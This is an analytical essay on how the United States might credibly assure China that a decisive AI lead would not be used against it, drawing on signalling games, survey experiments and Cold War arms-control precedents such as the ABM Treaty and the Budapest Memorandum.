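The newsletter Import AI, discussing the RAND work on preventive attack, asks whether it is better to tell policymakers in depth how much AI could change the world, or mostly to avoid the subject and hope that the machines bring stability when they arrive. It concedes that keeping leaders uninformed sounds crazy, but if belief in powerful AI makes attacks more likely, informing them is also risky.

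### Strikes on nuclear programmes

The closest precedents for an attack on an AI project are strikes on nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Iraq then put more people and money into a secret weapons programme, while Syria is not known to have tried again. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test, but President Johnson decided against it.

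The largest case is Iran. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites for 12 days. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's uranium enrichment plants except one at Isfahan. Iran had declared that plant to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, on 12 June. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day and the visit never took place. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

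The IAEA has also lost track of Iran's uranium. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) puts the stockpile at 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade. The IAEA's head has said it could be enough for up to ten bombs. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month, but they have been unable to since June 2025.

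The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader and hitting command posts, air defences, missile sites and airfields. Five months into the campaign, experts warned that Iran might still have the material for those ten bombs (ynet, *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*, 2026). In November, the United States and three European powers were still pressing Iran to readmit inspectors to the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Earlier that month, Iran had told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was publicly threatening more attacks.

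Governments do sometimes launch preventive attacks, even while inspectors are at work, which is a reason not to dismiss an attack on an AI project as unthinkable. But Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons. The United States does, so attacking American data centres would be far more dangerous for China. The attack might also be less likely to succeed, because engineers can copy a trained model to another site, which nobody can do with an enrichment plant. Replacing the chips would take longer, so an attack might delay the American project without ending it. Iran's reaction suggests that an attack could also make the project harder to monitor, since a country that expects more bombs has good reason to hide what it rebuilds.

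### Following instead of attacking

A state that is behind can also try to catch up quickly by copying or stealing the leader's technology. The Soviet Union did this after 1945, rather than attacking the United States to end the American nuclear monopoly. It ran a crash programme, helped by spies inside the American one, and tested its own bomb in 1949.

CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal Chinese technology if China reaches AGI first. American intelligence agencies would need to prepare for this because for decades they have not been organised to collect technological secrets. CNAS also makes the better-known proposal to rehearse stopping China before it reaches AGI.

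Adding this option to the rule can change the answer. Suppose q is 50 percent and t is 60 percent. China's expected loss is then 30 if it waits and 20 if it makes an attack that is certain to work. If it could instead cut q to 20 percent by spending 3 on espionage and a crash programme, its expected loss would be 15, so it would prefer following to even a perfect attack.

Following the leader works only if a rival gets a copy of its model soon enough to matter. If AI research speeds up as much as some expect, a model stolen in spring could be badly out of date by autumn, and China might lack the chips to run enough copies of it. Burdette and Demelash warn that a leader may also be tempted to attack if it sees its monopoly slipping.

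Locking down American AI laboratories would protect the United States' lead and keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals. But it would also prevent China from stealing the models, its easiest alternative to an attack. The better American companies guarded their models, the more the government would have to rely on its promise of restraint to dissuade China from attacking.

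## Which costs make a promise believable

If an American president promised never to threaten China's survival, China would have little reason to believe it, because a president who secretly planned to do so would say the same thing. The promise costs nothing to make and might prevent an attack. Scholars of international relations call such statements cheap talk, and they usually look for a cost that would make a promise more believable.

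A cost can make a promise believable in two ways. It can inform the rival, if a sincere state would accept the cost and an insincere one would not. It can also bind the state, if breaking the promise would do so much damage that even an insincere state would keep it. Either would be enough for China to believe a promise from the United States. If leaders in Beijing are sure that breaking the promise would be ruinous for the United States, they don't need to know whether the president is sincere.

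### The signalling game

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) uses a game to study how a state can show that it is willing to fight. Patell and Guest study the reverse problem of how a state can show that it will hold back. In their game, the United States first sends a signal, such as a public pledge, that carries a cost of m. China then attacks or waits, as in the previous section, without knowing whether the United States is restrained or aggressive. A war would cost each side c.

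A restrained United States would gain nothing by trampling China, while an aggressive one would gain V_D. Peace counts as zero for both countries. The examples below again use invented numbers, with V_D at 50 and c at 20. China attacks if it is sure that the United States will trample it. It also attacks if it sees no signal, because it then assumes that the United States will trample it.

An equilibrium is a pair of plans that neither country could improve on by changing its own plan alone. In a *pooling* equilibrium, both types of United States send the same signal. China learns nothing about which type it faces, so it can safely wait only if the signal binds both types. In a *separating* equilibrium, only the restrained type sends the signal. China then leaves that type alone and attacks the other, so war remains possible, but a restrained United States can avoid it.

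### Four kinds of cost

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts costs by when the state bears them and whether they depend on what it does later. Fearon had already described two of the four mechanisms, tying hands and sunk costs, and Quek added the other two. Most of the standard examples come from research on threats.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does its later behaviour matter? | Example |
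|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that voters would punish a leader for breaking |
| Sunk | Now | No | The money spent on mobilising troops |
| Installment | Later | No | The upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's territory |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, it can recover the cost by keeping its word | Bomb shelters, which pay off if the state goes to war as threatened |

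With tying hands, an aggressive United States gets 50 − m if it tramples China and zero if it holds back. If m is 30, it still gains 20 by trampling China, so China has good reason to attack first unless it thinks an aggressive United States is unlikely. Once m reaches 50, trampling gains nothing and both types hold back, which is a pooling equilibrium. Tying hands can't separate the types in this basic version of the game, because an aggressive state would rather make the pledge and live in peace than refuse and be attacked.

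For a public pledge, m would consist mainly of *audience costs*, the penalties that voters or foreign governments impose on leaders who break their word. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. But voters did punish a milder kind of broken promise in experiments. Levy, McKoy and colleagues, in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, found that Americans disapproved more of a president who joined a conflict after promising to stay out, and a later experiment by Quek also found that the public punishes such leaders. However, Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, reports that a 2023 attempt to replicate the Levy study failed, perhaps because these penalties depend on time and circumstances.

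Sunk costs also fail, because an aggressive state gains more from being believed than a restrained one does. Suppose the United States tried to prove its good intentions by giving a huge sum to a global health fund. A restrained United States would pay up to 20, because that is what it would lose in a war. An aggressive one would pay up to 70, because being believed would spare it the war and also let it gain 50 by dominating China later. Only a gift above 70 would deter the aggressive state from imitating the restrained one, but the restrained state would rather fight than give more than 20. China therefore can't learn anything from a gift that a restrained United States would be willing to make.

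Costly signals usually work because a sincere sender is willing to pay more than an insincere one. Here the insincere state would pay more, because it has more to gain from being believed. The money is also gone whatever the state does next, so having spent it gives an aggressive state no reason to hold back. Patell and Guest see one possible use for the spending, which is that voters might be angrier with a president who broke a promise they had paid for. That anger would be a tying-hands cost, but it would have to be very large to matter.

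Installment costs fail for the same reason. If the United States committed to paying the health fund every year, a restrained government would still accept a total of only 20, while an aggressive one would accept 70. Quek also points out that the state might stop paying. A country with a decisive advantage could cancel the payments more safely than any other.

Reducible costs work better. A state that builds bomb shelters recovers its costs by fighting, but Patell and Guest adapt the idea so that a state recovers them by not trampling its rival. For example, the United States might place assets in escrow with a third party, which would keep them if the United States trampled China. A deposit of 50 or more restrains both types, just as tying hands does, but it doesn't depend on voters or foreign governments being angry enough to punish anyone. In an early version of the idea, enemies in the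 Peloponnesian Wars sometimes exchanged hostages to secure a peace agreement, and would kill them if the other side broke it (Reiter 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*).

In Patell and Guest's version of the game, the state also loses its deposit if the rival attacks anyway. If the United States had deposited 50, it would lose 70 in the war instead of 20. It would therefore want to know, before paying the deposit, that it was large enough to reassure China.

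### When only a restrained state would sign

The game changes if an aggressive state would hate to leave its advantage unused. It might fear, for instance, that China would build its own powerful AI and end the American lead. Patell and Guest call the loss from holding back r, and apply it only to the aggressive type. With r at 30 and a tying-hands cost of 75, the United States faces these results after making its pledge, or −20 if it refuses to make one and China attacks:

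| Type of United States | Tramples China | Holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained | −75 | 0 |
| Aggressive | −25 | −30 |

The restrained state signs and holds back. The aggressive state would lose at least 25 by signing, so it prefers to refuse and lose 20 in the war. China can now tell the two apart. In general, this works if m is at least V_D + c, which is 70 here, and r is at least c. Reducible costs can separate the types under the same conditions, but sunk and installment costs still can't.

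These conditions describe a strange government, one so afraid of China catching up that it would rather fight a war now than keep its promise. It must also openly refuse to sign the pledge. A real government with such fears might sign and then quietly look for ways to weaken the penalty.

The same fear makes an aggressive state harder to restrain. With r at zero, a penalty of 60 was more than enough. With r at 30 and the same penalty, the state would sign, wait for its advantage and then trample China. It would end up at −10, compared with −30 for holding back or −20 for fighting at the start. Once it had signed, it would keep its promise only if the penalty reached 80, the sum of V_D and r. So if Chinese leaders misjudged how much an American government feared being overtaken, they might rely on a pledge that was too weak.

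### When overwhelming power shrinks the penalty

In the game, the penalty m stays the same from the day of the promise to the day the United States could break it. Patell and Guest's *power shift problem* is that powerful AI could make m much smaller in between. Suppose the penalty is a fixed sum of money worth 60 points today. If AI makes the American economy ten times as large, the same sum might matter only a tenth as much. The United States would then gain 50 points by trampling China and lose only 6. The penalty's size today would not reassure Chinese leaders who foresaw this.

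The United States could reduce that problem by tying the sum to the size of its economy. Damage to a reputation is harder to adjust. When a state breaks its word, other governments usually punish it in later dealings, for example by refusing to sign treaties with it. This works only while the state still needs something from them. A United States with a decisive advantage might no longer need allies or trading partners, or might be able to force them to cooperate.

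Patell and Guest think that some cost would remain. Ruling the world by force could be less attractive than leading it as a rich and admired country, and a powerful United States might outgrow its adversaries without attacking anyone. But they expect this cost to be too small to make a promise credible by itself, and aggressive leaders are the least likely to mind being feared.

The same problem makes good behaviour weaker evidence. Chinese analysts can't easily tell whether the United States respects a weaker country's independence on principle or because other powers would resist, and only principle would still restrain the United States if it gained a decisive advantage.

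A penalty can be useful even if it might not last. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 percent chance that the United States will be aggressive and a 30 percent chance that the penalty will have become too small by then. If these are independent, the chance that China is trampled after the United States gains an advantage is 15 percent, compared with 50 percent without the penalty. In the most demanding case of the previous section's decision rule, China would wait as long as this chance was no higher than 20 percent.

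### When the leaders change

The game also assumes that a restrained state stays restrained. Patell and Guest call the failure of this assumption the *type shift problem*. A new president may want different things from the last one, and people already in office can change their minds or be changed by the power itself. No official has ever held a decisive strategic advantage, so even a long career of caution is weak evidence of how someone would behave with one.

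Patell and Guest argue that China would attack if the chance of such a change were above c/V_B. They apply this limit to the pooling equilibrium for tying hands, but it doesn't follow there, because that equilibrium never relied on the United States being restrained. If m is 60, a newly aggressive government would lose 10 by trampling China and nothing by holding back, just like a government that had been aggressive all along.

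A change of leaders can break the pooling equilibrium only if it also changes the payoffs. The new leaders might see a gain of 80 in trampling China where an ordinary aggressive government would see 50, so a penalty of 60 would not deter them. Or the penalty might be only 30 for a president who doesn't care about foreign opinion or can blame the promise on a predecessor.

The type shift problem does more harm to the separating equilibrium. With m at 75 and r at 30, China trusts the United States because only a restrained government would have signed. If an aggressive government then takes over, it inherits the pledge without the intentions behind it. It would trample China, because doing so would leave it at −25 and holding back would leave it at −30. China would lose its independence even though it had judged the first government correctly. A penalty above 80 would deter both governments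 from trampling China. China is therefore safer with a promise that would bind the worst successor it can reasonably imagine than with proof that the current president means well.

If China made the promise, type shifts might be less frequent, because a Chinese leader does not face competitive elections. But Americans might also see fewer domestic institutions that could hold the next leader to the promise. Audience costs might still apply, since Quek mentions recent research suggesting that they matter in authoritarian countries too.

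### Experiments on assurances

Political scientists have studied belief in threats far more than belief in assurances. The two most relevant experiments on assurances both asked Americans about promises by China, so they are better evidence on how China could convince the United States than on how the United States could convince China.

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, reports a March 2018 survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Participants played a policy adviser in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's leader promised peaceful relations if the United States agreed and threatened "active measures" if it refused.

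The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some participants read that China had military superiority in the region, while others read that the United States did. Some read that China had kept a 2020 agreement to divide another island chain with Vietnam, while others read that it had later pressed Vietnam for more. Everyone then judged whether China would still challenge the American military presence if the United States gave up the islands.

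A record of restraint raised participants' average belief in China's assurance from 1.72 to 2.06 on a scale from 0 to 4. Chinese military superiority lowered it by 0.18 points. Both effects were statistically significant, but neither was large. Even with the good record, average belief was close to the middle of the scale, and the record explained only about 2 percent of the variation in answers. But the record also made participants about 13 percent less willing to advise resisting the demand.

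China's power had the opposite effect on its threats, making them more believable by 0.40 points. The record of restraint made no clear difference to them. A strong state can therefore build a reputation for restraint without making its threats look weak, and it needs that reputation more than a weak state does.

In this experiment, though, the broken agreement also involved aggressive behaviour, so participants who distrusted China might have been reacting more to the pressure on Vietnam than to the broken promise. Takei avoided this problem in a survey of 1,515 American adults in May 2024. Everyone read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Half of them also read that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. Both halves read about the same behaviour, so any difference in their answers came from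 the broken commitment.

For China, the information about the commitment lowered belief in its future promises by 0.40 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and the share of participants who were at least somewhat likely to believe those promises fell by 18 percentage points. Japan's score fell by only 0.16 points, from 3.07 to 2.91, and its share fell by 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Americans seem to have judged Japan, an ally, less harshly than China, a rival, for much the same behavior.

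That difference could weaken an American promise to China, because the United States probably cares most about its reputation among its allies, whose governments may be the most willing to forgive a breach. If Japanese or British voters judged an American breach as leniently as Americans judged Japan's, much of the international audience cost would disappear even before any shift in power.

Takei's results were also weaker for participants' support for the new policy, their willingness to work with the government, and their trust in the government and its citizens. Only three of the eight comparisons showed a significant loss, and none of these measures showed that China suffered more than Japan. People could distrust a country's promises and still want to cooperate with it. Takei leaves open whether states that expect to lose some of their reputation are more likely to be believed in the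 first place.

Neither experiment included a state that others could no longer punish. In the Cebul study, China was at most the stronger military power in one region, and the United States could still have fought it there or elsewhere. That difference in power had a small effect, but a decisive advantage could have a larger one.

Cebul and colleagues give two reasons why a good reputation helps make a promise believable. First, a state may keep its word so that others will believe it in the next dispute, but a state with a decisive advantage might never need to be believed again. Second, a good record may show that the state's aims are limited. This could reassure a rival even if the state had a decisive advantage, as long as its leaders and aims stayed the same. Cebul and colleagues accept that evidence of limited aims can't on its own prevent a war caused by a commitment problem, in which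 a state might later break its promise even though everyone understands its present aims.

Ordinary Americans might also judge promises differently from Chinese leaders. Some evidence suggests that the gap between publics and leaders is modest, but it concerns threats, not promises. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, surveyed members of Israel's parliament and found that both tying hands and sinking costs affected how resolved they thought a state was, and that the public reacted to both signals too.

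Quek's experiments, with 1,707 American adults, compared all four kinds of cost. One imaginary country threatened another with war, and participants rated the threat's credibility from 0 to 6. They saw a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". For sunk costs, the average scores were 3.42, 2.99 and 4.27, so a small cost made the threat no more credible than no cost did. Tying hands and installment costs followed a similar pattern, although the gain from high installment costs was too small to be clear. For reducible costs, even a small cost raised credibility, with scores of 3.11, 4.04 and 4.95.

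If people judge assurances as they judge threats, a small sacrifice would do little to make an American promise believable unless the United States could recover it by keeping its word. It is more worrying that people found a threat more credible after a large payment that could not be recovered. A leader who judged a promise of restraint the same way could be wrongly reassured, because in Patell and Guest's game an aggressive state would gladly make such a payment to be left alone.

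### When threats weaken the promise

The United States will probably want to threaten China as well as reassure it. For example, it could warn that it would retaliate against any attack on American data centres. Such a threat works only if the target believes that complying will keep it safe. If China expects the United States to overpower it anyway, it has little to gain from leaving the data centres alone.

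Reid Pauly of Brown University calls this difficulty the assurance dilemma, and examines it through the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024). In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to a later book, he explains that the steps that make a state's threats more severe and more believable also undermine its promise to spare a target that complies.

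The decision rule shows how this could go wrong for the United States. Suppose again that China tolerates a 20 percent chance of being trampled, and that it puts the actual chance at 18 percent and waits. The United States then deploys new missiles to deter an attack. These raise the cost of war from 20 to 25, so China now tolerates a 25 percent chance. But if the missiles also convince Chinese leaders that the chance of being trampled is 30 percent, China attacks.

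Pauly's work is a case study of bargaining with a weaker country, so it applies only partly here. A government in Iran's position can still respond if the other side breaks its word, for example by restarting its nuclear work. China might have no comparable response once the United States had a decisive advantage. China would have to decide whether to believe the assurance before giving up its chance to attack, so a threat that made the assurance less believable could do more harm than in ordinary coercion.

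The United States may also be unwilling to accept a penalty large enough to bind it. Reiter argues that, contrary to a widely held view, governments avoid tying their hands. In his account, governments during the Cold War wanted to remain free to stay out of a war they might later regret. A promise of restraint carries less risk of dragging a state into the wrong war, because it commits the state not to attack. But American leaders could still worry that the penalty would stop them from responding if China became dangerous, or that it would be triggered by mistake. They would then look for exceptions, and Chinese leaders would have to wonder how an aggressive American president might use them.

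## Promises of restraint between past rivals

Games and surveys can only suggest how leaders would treat a promise of restraint, but governments have also made such promises. Five cases, all involving Washington or Moscow, bear on whether China could believe one about AI. Four questions apply to each case: what the promising state gave up, whether the other side could check that the promise was kept, whether it believed the promise, and whether the promise held.

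### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. The military historian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread, but that leaders often advocated it cryptically because striking first went against a powerful American ideal.

Historians disagree about whether the United States held back by choice. Wellerstein (2025) portrays President Truman as never wanting to use the bomb again. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the defence secretary asked Truman to transfer custody of the bombs from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to the military. Truman replied that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", since it wiped out women, children and unarmed people, and he refused the request two days later. Full civilian custody ended during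 the Korean War. According to *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*, Truman then let the military have a few weapons as part of an unspoken bargain that allowed him to dismiss General MacArthur.

But the United States may also have held back because it had too few bombs. It had 2 at the end of 1945, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the air force asked for at least 123 in September 1945, when there was material for one or two. The stockpile passed 123 only in 1949, the year the American monopoly ended. Even then, a committee set up by the American military chiefs concluded that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, according to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. American planners expected the Red Army to overrun most of Western Europe within months.

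A reluctant president and a weak arsenal would have led to much the same behaviour, so both explanations fit the facts. The Korean War is a slightly better test because the arsenal was growing fast by then. Holloway finds that Truman never seriously considered using the bomb there, but also that American officials saw few good targets and that the allies strongly objected.

Stalin could not see Truman's reluctance, and American officials did not want him to. Wellerstein describes a secret policy paper of September 1948 warning that if the Soviets had "the slightest reason" to doubt that America would use the bomb, they might become more aggressive. Any comfort Stalin had came from American weakness. In 1949 he judged that the United States was less ready to attack than the Soviet Union was to fight off an attack. In the decision rule's terms, he relied on a low q, the chance that his rival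 could overpower him, and not on a low t, the chance that it would want to.

Truman's feelings would not have bound his successor either, and one election was enough to produce the type shift problem. In March 1953 President Eisenhower told his National Security Council that he and his secretary of state agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed.

### Who would disarm first

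In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs. The offer was based on a State Department report that proposed an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that none would have a great advantage if the system collapsed. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan at the United Nations, added swift punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that the United States could have learned what the Soviet Union had, then abandoned the plan and kept its bombs.

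Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all states destroy their atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had any atomic weapons, so each government was asking the other to expose itself first. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

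Better drafting might not have helped. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any inspections that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. American bomber crews lacked details about Soviet targets, for instance, and inspectors touring mines and factories could have supplied them.

Neither government seems to have expected the other to accept. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from November 1946 in which Foreign Minister Molotov got Stalin's approval to add permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposal, which the Americans had attacked for omitting it. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Stalin would not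 accept a plan that might lock in the American advantage even for a short time. By Zaidi and Dafoe's account, the American government had also lost hope by mid-1946 and was negotiating for propaganda. At the end of the year, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then ended the plan.

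### A kept promise that the rival doubted

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return, and the United States destroyed its stocks. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other states signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or keeping such weapons. The United States gave up relatively little, because Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks.

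The convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme soon after signing. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The government blamed bad meat, and President Yeltsin did not admit until 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

Many Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too, although it is disputed how much this suspicion drove the Soviet programme rather than merely excusing it. The United States had kept its promise for 22 years when Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior manager of the Soviet programme, toured American sites in December 1991. He later wrote that he had believed in a secret American programme until that visit, when he found nothing like his own.

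In 2001 American journalists revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. Officials called this defensive research, but some arms control experts thought it broke the Biological Weapons Convention. Examining the bomblet could not settle the argument, because the same device could serve defensive or offensive purposes. AI that helps to design both vaccines and pathogens would be similarly hard to judge.

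### Thirty years without a missile shield

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is the closest precedent for a promise not to threaten a rival's survival. The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed not to build a nationwide missile defence, which might have let one of them strike first and escape retaliation. Each could still defend two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each site, and in 1974 they reduced the limit to one site.

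Both sides could check compliance from space. Missile defences then needed enormous radars that took years to build, and the treaty prohibited interference with the satellites used to detect them. In 1983 the United States spotted a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation in 1989, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar. The Reagan administration argued in 1985 that the treaty permitted tests of some space-based defences, which angered several of the Americans who had negotiated it. Despite these disputes, neither side built a nationwide defence while the treaty lasted.

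Either country could leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, saying that the treaty hindered defence against missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states, and the treaty ended the following June. Strictly speaking, he broke no promise, since both sides had agreed to the exit clause. But the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Russia could do little to punish the withdrawal. President Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. In 2018, however, he presented new weapons designed to get past missile defences and blamed the American withdrawal for them.

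The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let either side withdraw on six months' notice. That was tolerable because a missile shield would have taken far longer than six months to build. China could not accept the same clause in a promise about AI if it thought the United States could turn its lead in AI into usable military power within six months.

### How Gorbachev came to be trusted

Western governments expected Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, to deceive them. When he suspended nuclear tests that summer, American officials dismissed it as propaganda, partly because the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests. His later steps required the Soviet Union to give up more. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, it destroyed 1,846 missiles while the United States destroyed 846, and it let American inspectors keep watch at the gates of a missile factory.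 In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without demanding matching cuts. Soviet forces left Afghanistan two months later, and that autumn he let Eastern Europe's communist governments fall.

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd models how states can build trust when neither knows whether the other would return cooperation or exploit it. One of them can find out by taking a limited risk before the stakes become larger. If this first step is too small, a deceitful state will take it too, and if it is too large, even an honest state won't dare. Kydd concludes that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation.

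Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tank divisions were worth 10 points to a Soviet leader who wanted only to defend his country and 60 to one who planned to attack. If Western trust was worth 30 points to either leader, only the peaceful one would withdraw the divisions to gain it. Western governments could then infer from a withdrawal that the leader did not plan to attack.

But if being trusted would let the aggressive leader win 100 points later by some other means, he would withdraw the tanks as well. The aggressive state in Patell and Guest's game has the same motive to imitate a restrained one, so Kydd's condition does not hold there. An American government that expected AI to bring it a decisive advantage could scrap thousands of tanks and still trample China. Its sacrifice would be informative only if it reduced what AI could do for an aggressor.

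Scholars also dispute how much Gorbachev's signals explain. Some argue that a failing economy left him little choice, in which case his cuts were better evidence of weakness than of goodwill. Others stress his ideas or his personal relationship with President Reagan. Trust came slowly. George H. W. Bush's administration spent its first months in 1989 reviewing American policy, and some officials still suspected that Gorbachev wanted time to recover before renewing the rivalry.

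Gorbachev lost power in December 1991, but his successors could not use the missiles he had destroyed. The last Russian troops left Germany in 1994, and the missile treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned weapon.

In 1990 several Western leaders had given Gorbachev looser assurances that NATO would not move east. Historians still argue over whether they meant only East Germany or all of Eastern Europe, and no treaty contained the wider promise. NATO admitted its first former Soviet allies from the region in 1999.

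### Ukraine gives up its weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, and by mid-1996 it had sent the last warheads to Russia. Russia had kept control of the launch codes, so experts disagree about whether Ukraine could have turned the arsenal into a working deterrent.

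Officials could count the warheads leaving Ukraine but had no way to verify Russia's intentions twenty years later. Ukrainian negotiators had doubts and asked for binding guarantees of protection, but they got only political assurances. They signed partly because they needed Western money and good relations. If a dispute arose, the signatories only had to consult one another. They also promised to seek help for Ukraine from the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if someone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons.

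Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Putin suggested in March 2014 that the revolution in Kyiv had created a new state and that Russia had signed no binding documents with it. A state could evade a promise to China in the same way if the promise protected "the Chinese government" and that government then changed.

In 1994, Ukraine had to give up a source of protection, though a doubtful one, before it could find out whether the promise would be kept. China would be in a similar position if it passed up its last chance to stop an American AI project.

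### What went with belief, and what with durability

| Case | What the promising state gave up | Could the rival check? | Did it believe the promise? | Did the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear monopoly and Baruch Plan | Nothing: it offered its bombs, but only at the end of the process | No | No | It never took effect |
| US biological weapons | Weapons of modest value | Not until 1991 | Apparently not | Largely |
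| ABM Treaty | A nationwide missile defence | Yes, by satellite | Largely | For 30 years |
| Gorbachev's cuts | Missiles, troops and tanks | Yes, partly on site | Gradually | Largely |
| Budapest Memorandum | The freedom to use force against Ukraine | Only by seeing a breach | With doubts | Russia broke it after 20 years |

Rivals believed a state's promises when they could check them and when the state gave up something an aggressor would have wanted to keep. Sincerity did much less to convince them. The United States seems to have meant its promise on biological weapons, yet Soviet officials remained suspicious for two decades. If China made a promise about AI, it would probably need to accept more inspection than the United States would, as Gorbachev did, because outsiders can learn less from the press and parliament of a closed political system.

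These promises held or failed for different reasons. The ABM Treaty lasted while the Soviet Union could answer a missile shield by building more missiles, and the United States left it a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia broke its promise not to attack Ukraine after the nuclear weapons there had been removed. Both promises ended once the other side was less able to respond, which is the power shift problem on a small scale. Gorbachev's cuts survived a change of leader because they were hard to reverse. The biological weapons promise is weaker evidence that restraint can last, since the United States had little reason to want those weapons back.

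These patterns may not apply elsewhere. Five chosen cases can't prove a general rule, especially when several involve the same two powers and some of the same officials. Inspections in the late 1980s may have resulted from growing trust as much as they created it. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the whole struggle over atomic control as roughly one observation, whose outcome a single shock could have changed, and they warn that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

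More importantly, none of these states expected a permanent advantage that its rival could not counter. In 1944 two senior American science officials advised that other countries could catch up on the atomic bomb within four years, and even the optimists of the later 1940s were mostly thinking no more than a decade ahead. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can absorb an attack and retaliate, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. The leaders in these cases were giving up advantages they expected to be limited or temporary, so none of their promises faced the power shift problem at full strength.

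## Diplomatic assurances and legal limits on the use of force

The United States could start reassuring China immediately by talking to its leaders, and could follow up by changing its own laws on the use of force. Neither step needs new technology. But an aggressive president could lie in the talks and look for ways around the laws.

### What talk can do

Even a promise that any government could easily make can shift beliefs a little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese leaders see a 50 percent chance that the American government is aggressive. A restrained government would certainly promise restraint, and an aggressive one would do so 90 percent of the time. The promise should lower the Chinese estimate from 50 to about 47 percent. Now suppose that American officials describe the same peaceful aims for five years without contradicting one another, and that an aggressive government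 would manage this only half the time. The estimate should then fall from 50 to 33 percent. Patell and Guest argue similarly, without numbers, that sustained contact gives a rival noisy but useful evidence about American aims.

Consistency would be weaker evidence if China made the promise, because Chinese officials rarely contradict their leaders in public, whatever those leaders intend.

Diplomats can also point out what both countries stand to gain. Patell and Guest give the example of AI that helps eradicate diseases, which would benefit China too. Under the decision rule, such gains make waiting more attractive. If China expected medical progress worth 5 points from staying at peace, the highest chance of being trampled that it would tolerate in the most demanding case would rise from 20 to 25 percent.

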